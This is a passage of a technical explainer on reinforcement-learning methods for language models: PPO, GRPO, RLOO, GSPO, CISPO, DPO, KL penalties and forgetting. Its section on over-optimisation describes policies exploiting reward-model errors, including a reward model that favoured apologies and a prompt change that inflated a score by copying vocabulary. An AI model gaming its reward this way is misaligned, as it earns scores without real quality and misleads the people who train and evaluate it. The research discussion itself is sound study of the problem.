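| 465 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| km | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At λ = 0, "About" gets no credit, which seems fair, but the whole calculation depends on the value model's predictions, so the policy learns from any errors in them. At λ = 1, each advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction before that token. This removes the bias from those errors but adds noise, because a token also gets credit or blame for everything that happened to follow it. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models.

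The finer division of credit may not help. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as λ fell, so the version that relied least on the value model's intermediate predictions did best, possibly because value models for text are hard to train. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, the value model has to be accurate at every token, but the reward model usually gives a score only at the last one.

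### Clipping the update

Writing long answers takes much of the time in a training run, so developers often take several update steps on each batch of rollouts. After the first step, however, the rollouts come from an out-of-date policy. To correct for this, the program multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

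where $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change. Maximising $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ with no restraint can push the policy very far on the strength of a few old samples. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation, prevented this with a strict limit on KL divergence, but it was complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a simpler objective:

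$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With the usual ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

In the toy example, the first step raised "km" from 50% to 62.2%, a ratio of 1.245. Its term in the objective is the smaller of 1.245 × 0.5 and 1.2 × 0.5, which is 0.6. Raising the probability further would leave the term at 0.6, so its gradient is zero. "Miles" has fallen to 37.8%, a ratio of 0.755. Its advantage is −0.5, so its term is the smaller of −0.378 and −0.4, which is −0.4, and its gradient is also zero. A second step on the same batch therefore changes nothing, whereas without clipping it would have raised "km" to about 72.5%.

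Taking the minimum means that clipping only stops movement in the direction the advantage already favours:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | push up | push up | no push |
| Negative advantage | no push | push down | push down |

If updates for other answers happened to drag a good answer's ratio down to 0.7, for instance, PPO would still push it back up.

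Clipping can slow a policy's drift but does not limit how far it eventually goes. The ratio in the example is already past 1.2, and nothing pulls it back. All tokens share the same weights, so an update for one token can change the probability of another whose own push is zero. The limit also applies to only one batch at a time. When the program draws new answers, the 62.2% policy becomes the new $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the ratio returns to 1, and another average step of the same size takes "km" to 72.5% after all.

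Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with 21 runs for each setting. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task, the running "half-cheetah". These policies started with random weights. Clipping matters much less for a language model, which can already write good answers when reinforcement learning begins.

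### One iteration of PPO

PPO for a language model uses four models. Training changes the weights of the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model, which is a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of its reward model, presumably because a model that can score finished answers is a good starting point for predicting the scores of unfinished ones. With their settings, one iteration goes as follows.

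1. The program takes 512 prompts, and the policy writes an answer to each at temperature 1, up to about 1,000 tokens long.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The score counts as a reward for the answer's last token.
3. The reference model calculates the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. The program subtracts a penalty at every token where the policy gives a higher probability than the reference model, and adds a bonus where it gives a lower one.
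4. The value model predicts the remaining reward at each token, and the program calculates the advantages with GAE.
5. The program splits the batch at random into eight groups of 64 answers and takes one update step on each, with clipping at 0.2. It also trains the value model to predict the observed rewards better.
6. The updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, and the next iteration begins with new answers.

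In InstructGPT's run, the policy generated 256,000 answers over 500 iterations. The run used about 31,000 different prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times. People did not have to label any of these prompts.

The adjustment in the third step is $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token. Its average over the policy's own answers is −β times the KL divergence from the reference model. InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 2 ≈ 0.014. Over a hundred such tokens, the penalty adds up to 1.39 points, more than the 1.2-point gap between the answer in kilometres and the answer in miles. A long answer in an unfamiliar style can therefore end up with a lower adjusted reward than a plainer one that the reward model scored lower.

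The reference model and $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ are easy to confuse, since both are earlier copies of the policy. The program replaces $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ after every batch, and clipping limits how far the policy moves from it within that batch. InstructGPT's reference model never changed, so the KL penalty applied to the policy's total distance from its starting point.

To counter their first version's losses on reading and translation tests, Ouyang and colleagues went on training the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

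$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(z) \big],$$

where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ = 27.8. The program used eight pretraining examples for every rollout. It calculated both gradients for each group of answers, multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8, and added them together. This greatly reduced the losses on the tests and barely affected how much labellers liked the answers. Ouyang and colleagues called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they normally mean by "InstructGPT". So even this early assistant was the product of a reward model, a penalty for drifting and a large dose of web text, rather than of the reward alone.

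### Replacing the value model with more answers

The value model is often as large as the policy, and training it takes a lot of memory and computing time. It mainly supplies a baseline, which developers can get with fewer resources by having the policy answer the same prompt several times and comparing the scores.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others. For k answers to one prompt,

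$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving out the answer's own score keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the baseline does not change the average update. RLOO also drops the probability ratio and clipping, and treats the whole answer as a single action. It adds up the KL penalty over the answer and subtracts the total from the score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. It subtracts the average of the whole group of G answers and divides by the standard deviation of their scores:

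$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If four answers to a sum earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which keeps the advantages simpler to calculate.

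DeepSeek used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each question in a batch. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training made the model's most common answer correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. This suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent at finding answers it could already reach. That is unsurprising, because the policy gradient acts directly only on answers the model samples. But this was one small model in early 2024, and the result may not hold for the much longer training runs since then.

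GRPO saves memory, but drawing more answers takes time, and every line of an answer gets the same credit. If a long solution goes wrong in its last line, GRPO discourages the correct lines above it just as strongly. DeepSeek got better results when a second type of reward model scored each step of the solution, but this offsets some of the memory saving.

When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, so only the KL penalty can change the weights. This happens when a question is too easy or too hard for the current policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a workaround in which the program collects answers with nonzero advantages and updates the policy only when it has a full batch of them.

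Dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias. If one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, whereas each correct answer gets 1 if half are correct. GRPO therefore learns most strongly from questions the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes the division, which leaves RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor. Lambert is not sure this is always an improvement, because a rare correct answer to a hard question may be what a developer wants the model to learn from.

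Standard GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which can leave a model prone to long wrong answers. DAPO, another variant, weights every token in the batch equally, while Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed maximum length instead of each answer's own length. Each of these choices changes what a model learns from the same reward model.

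### A controlled comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods using the same reward model for each combination of dataset and starting model. They trained Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to write summaries and to hold helpful and harmless conversations, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with reference answers from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

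| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. REINFORCE also beat PPO with one answer per prompt and no value model, so extra sampling does not fully explain the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO is designed to handle noisy updates, a problem that language models mostly do not have. After pretraining and SFT, only a few tokens are likely at each point, so the updates are less noisy than in robotics and the value model is less necessary. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the results.

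This is good evidence that simpler methods can match PPO, but the size of the gap is less certain. PPO has many settings and is hard to tune, so its score of 32.0 on the Llama conversations may partly reflect a poor configuration. GPT-4, the judge, may also have favoured longer answers, as AI judges often do, which would have helped RLOO. In one printed example, about why stretching too hard hurts, the PPO model wrote one short sentence and the RLOO model wrote three. The models were also small by current standards.

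### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Much of the field has moved away from value models. DeepSeek used GRPO for V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) and again for its reasoning model R1. GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can check each answer and it is natural to sample many answers to one question. In a university lecture, *“Modern” RL for LMs*, Ivison (2025) presented DAPO, CISPO and GSPO as current techniques. All three descend from GRPO and differ mainly in how they handle the probability ratio.

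Ratios for single tokens can be erratic in long answers and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Once a token's ratio crosses the clipping limit, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping can therefore hold back a key step in a solution if the step starts out improbable, because a small absolute rise in its probability, for example from 1% to 1.3%, takes its ratio past 1.2.

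Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), from 2025, calculates one ratio for the whole answer instead:

$$\rho_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, if one token has a ratio of 1.5 and the rest have a ratio of 1, GRPO stops pushing up that token. The ratio for the whole answer is only 1.0002, so GSPO keeps it. Averaging makes the ratios so small that the clipping limits have to be tight as well, and Lambert lists defaults of 0.9997 and 1.0004. When an answer does cross the limit in the direction its advantage favours, all its tokens lose their push together.

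Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), which the Chinese developer MiniMax introduced in 2025, keeps a ratio for each token but clips it differently. The program caps the ratio, treats the result as a fixed number, and uses it to multiply the ordinary policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big].$$

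Every token with a nonzero advantage therefore still contributes to the update. In the toy example, PPO stopped at 62.2%. With the same limits of 0.8 and 1.2, CISPO would take a second step on the same batch, to about 73%. The cap biases the update but prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating it.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Probability ratio | When a ratio crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
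| PPO | value model | per token | the token may lose its push |
| RLOO | other answers to the prompt | none | does not apply |
| GRPO | the group's average | per token | the token may lose its push |
| GSPO | the group's average | per answer | the whole answer may lose its push |
| CISPO | the group's average | per token | the token keeps a capped push |

Lambert cautions that GSPO and CISPO were built for very large models, and that their benefits are less clear in small experiments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this family of methods by training the policy directly on the preference pairs.

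More recent work addresses a mismatch between the copy of the model that writes answers and the copy being trained, which earlier versions of these methods largely ignored. Large training systems run the two copies on separate groups of chips, often without waiting for each other, so the copy that writes answers may be slightly out of date. Even with identical weights, the two can give slightly different probabilities because they use different software and numerical precision, and these differences add up over thousands of tokens. A common correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the two copies' probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

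Score centring, from a 2026 paper by Marek and Ryabinin, corrects a further error. The average gradient of log π is zero only if the answers come from the same distribution that the program is updating. If they come from a slightly different one, a remainder pushes the weights in the same direction whichever token the program drew. Score centring calculates and subtracts this remainder. According to Lambert, many leading laboratories have quietly adopted the method.

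The number of update steps per batch still varies widely. DAPO takes 16. Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant, took four for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for the 405-billion-parameter one, to keep training stable. With one step per batch, the ratio is always 1, so clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty. Many developers of reasoning models have also removed the KL penalty.

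## Limiting how far training moves the model

PPO's per-token penalty adds up to β times the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over the policy's own answers. For a given prompt x, training with this penalty tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reward moves the model towards high-scoring answers, while the penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. A short calculation gives the policy that best balances the two and also leads to a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model.

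### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

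$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Putting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose there are two possible answers. The better one starts at 30% and has a reward of 1, and the worse one starts at 70% and has a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and 1, so the weighted probabilities are 2.217 and 0.7. Dividing by their sum puts the better answer at 76%. The objective is then 0.535, compared with 0.30 for keeping the starting probabilities and 0.40 for always giving the better answer. With β = 0.1, the better answer's multiplier is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and its probability exceeds 99.9%.

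At the optimum, training changes the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, so only the gap between their rewards, $\Delta r$, matters. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a gap of 1.2 points, as between the answers in kilometres and in miles, gives a factor of about $10^{26}$, so this β limits the model very little. That run probably ended far short of the optimum after its 500 iterations, so the length of a run also limits how far the policy moves.

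### Answers that start at zero

An answer that the reference model cannot produce stays impossible however high its reward, because its probability is zero and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. A policy that did produce the answer would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, so any finite limit on KL divergence rules it out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this fact in a proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

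Language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare. But if an answer starts with a probability of $10^{-40}$, a run that samples 256,000 answers will almost certainly never draw it, so no update can reinforce it directly. Training can still produce new behaviour by combining steps the model can already do. A model that gets each step of a 30-step solution right 90% of the time completes the whole solution only 4% of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the rate for the whole solution rises to 74%.

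Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this by controlling which methods a model had learned before reinforcement learning. In some of their arithmetic puzzles, the model had to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forwards. In others, it had to find an unknown starting number, which is easiest by working backwards. They fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short puzzles.

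Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then took the mixed version to at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, and neither learned the missing method. The runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so longer training might still teach it. But a developer who wants behaviour that the starting model almost never shows is better off making that behaviour more likely before reinforcement learning. SFT on demonstrations can do this. An instruction in the prompt can too, and it changes the probabilities in a way that resembles the formula for π\*.

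### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut in the formula that solves for the reward. It expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so a developer can treat the policy itself as a reward model and fit it to people's judgements. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels:

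$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\hat r(y)$ is the implied reward of answer $y$. DPO adjusts the policy's weights to minimise the average of −log P over the recorded pairs. It needs no reward model, value model or sampling during training.

The two-answer example confirms the algebra. With β = 0.5, the better answer rises from 30% to 76%, so its implied reward is 0.5 × ln(0.76/0.30) ≈ 0.465. The worse answer falls from 70% to 24%, so its implied reward is 0.5 × ln(0.24/0.70) ≈ −0.535. The difference is exactly 1, as it was for the original rewards. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of labellers choose the better answer. If 73% of them do, DPO's loss is lowest when the model gives the better answer 76% of the time, the same share that the KL-penalised objective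 produces.

Each DPO update makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. As with a reward model, the corrections are larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn conversations, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

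DPO saves work by training on a fixed set of answers, but this leaves other answers unchecked. The loss depends only on how the two recorded answers compare, not on where the remaining probability goes. If other answers are possible, the better one could fall from 30% to 3% and the worse one from 70% to 0.95%. The implied rewards would still differ by 1 and the loss would be the same, but 96% of the probability would now belong to answers that nobody had judged. Reinforcement learning would sample those answers and score them. When judgements are unanimous, the gap between the implied rewards also keeps growing, as a reward model's does, and β no longer sets a stopping point.

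Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend collecting judgements on the starting model's own answers. When the judged answers come from elsewhere, they first train the reference model on the preferred ones.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the effect of fixed data by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions in four ways. GRPO and a simple form of REINFORCE used answers the model had just written. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO, used fixed answers from outside the model. At the same accuracy on the new questions, the fixed-data methods moved the model further in KL divergence and made it lose more of its earlier abilities. Methods that also trained on wrong answers did about as well as their counterparts that used only correct ones, so the source of the answers seems to have made the difference. However, SimPO has no reference model in its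 loss, so the result may not fully apply to DPO.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The formula for π\* multiplies whatever the reward model measures, including its mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers that start at 49%, 49% and 2% and have a true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Suppose that only the rare third answer has this feature. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the worst answer first. The optimum at different values of β is:

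| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises with each row of the table. Quality initially rises too, because the policy shifts from the second answer to the first, but it collapses as the third becomes dominant. This fall in quality while the score keeps rising is called over-optimisation. Before training, the third answer was so rare that a test on ordinary answers could easily have missed that its score was too high.

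Stiennon and colleagues observed the same pattern in 2020 with summaries. When they optimised harder against their reward model, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. At the extreme, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's choices.

Mapping the whole curve with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these judgements, and optimised policies against the proxies. They could then see the gold score of any policy without asking anyone. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

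$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. In both formulas a determines the early gain and b how soon the gold score turns down. Best-of-n, for instance, peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

The square root appears because a small change in the policy changes the average reward in proportion to its size, but the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2022 that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL divergence during RLHF, and the proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments eventually followed much the same pattern.

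Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better. It did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same results, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

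Gao and colleagues calculate that if the proxy's errors were only random noise without unusually large extremes, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score but never decline. Since it did decline, training must have favoured answers that the proxy overrates, either because of their kind or because of unusually large random errors.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible, since stopping the policy earlier is still valuable in a run that would otherwise move it too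 far.

### Detecting and delaying over-optimisation

Lambert reports that a KL penalty relative to a reference policy is still the most common control in 2026. How much divergence to allow is a harder question. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the number of preference comparisons, M. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the attainable gain in real reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

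Once K exceeds log M, moving the model further brings no more real improvement, because the judgements do not contain enough information to guide further changes. Doubling the data raises this limit by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gold score was close to linear in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The tests reweighted or selected sampled answers instead of training a policy, so they may miss problems that arise in a real training run.

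Rubrics have not removed the problem. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The paper's remedy is to leave out part of the rubric during training.

Real quality often rises and then falls, but it can also fall from the beginning, or fall first and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, since it still ranks them correctly. A score can also rise without real improvement when the weights stay fixed. The paper describes a prompt change that raised a score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected vocabulary,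 with no improvement in finding actual defects.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise too, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. How often GPT-4 preferred their answers fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made things worse. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), performance can start to decline before training has gone through the data once, so a developer can't rely on a short run to avoid the problem.

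Gold models exist only in experiments, so a developer needs other warning signs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal states differed clearly between over-optimised and normal answers, though the comparison covered only 16 answers. The paper uses this idea to build a reward model that takes the policy's internal states as input and adapts as they change. Developers can also collect new judgements and retrain the reward model during the run. According to the 2026 survey, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

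Another approach makes the reward harder to exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains the reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers, and policies trained with it did well without a KL penalty. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that an answer beats a reference answer. This reward cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from rare, heavily overrated answers that a KL penalty barely discourages. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, but if the reward model overrates the answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about one point. With the bounded reward, it could rise by at most 0.001.

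Some researchers keep the reward model and change the constraint. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies where the gradient is small. This usually worked better than either a KL penalty or periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy, although replacing the reference model worked slightly better with the strongest reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures drift in a compressed internal representation instead of token by token, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

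### How many weights change

KL divergence measures how much a model's answers change, but the weights behind them can change by very different amounts. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. The changed weights were spread through nearly all parts of the model. When the researchers repeated two of the runs, training only the weights that had changed, they got almost identical models.

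Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give. SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers left under 8% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%.

Later work attributes much of the pattern to rounding. Models usually run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 for the change to register, but a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but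 about 99% were unchanged after rounding. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes accumulate, so more of the 16-bit weights change as a run goes on. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared.

Rounding only partly explains why so many weights stay unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a method suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, tended to change the same regions, which suggests that the starting weights influence where the larger changes occur. The number of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much training altered the model's behaviour, since many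 tiny changes can matter together.

### What the model forgets

A model trained on a new task often gets worse at old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO and SFT on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, without a KL penalty, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with GRPO improved on the new task while their old abilities barely changed. Those trained with SFT reached similar accuracy but lost much more of their old abilities, especially in mathematics.

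The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the trained model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96% in a small image network, where the researchers could run many more experiments. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

This network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. SFT pushed it towards an arbitrary choice of labels, while reinforcement learning rewarded every correct label and so let the network keep the ones it already tended to give. As β approaches zero, the formula for π\* has the same effect, removing wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the labels that required the least KL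 divergence, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than whether a model trained on its own text. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the token probabilities of larger teachers, using text written by either the student or the teacher. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, with little difference between the two sources of text. Both versions copied the same teacher, though, so they may have ended up with similar distributions. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the method used to train it. Reinforcement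 learning also tends to use low learning rates, because higher ones make it unstable, and this may explain some of its apparent advantage over SFT.

SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it also teaches the examples' style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple one-token classifier, where fitting the style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's existing circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

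Reinforcement learning after SFT can repair some of the damage SFT causes. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, then tested them with values of 11, 12 and 13. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.5% on the changed rules early in SFT and 9.0% at the end. Reinforcement learning with PPO then raised its score to 15.4%. When SFT had gone on too long, reinforcement learning could no longer restore the lost performance.

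Reinforcement learning can also make a model forget what it learned earlier in the same run. Once every sampled answer to a question is correct, GRPO gets no training signal from that question. Updates for other questions can then make the model worse at it, and if the model stops answering it correctly altogether, there are no correct answers to reinforce.

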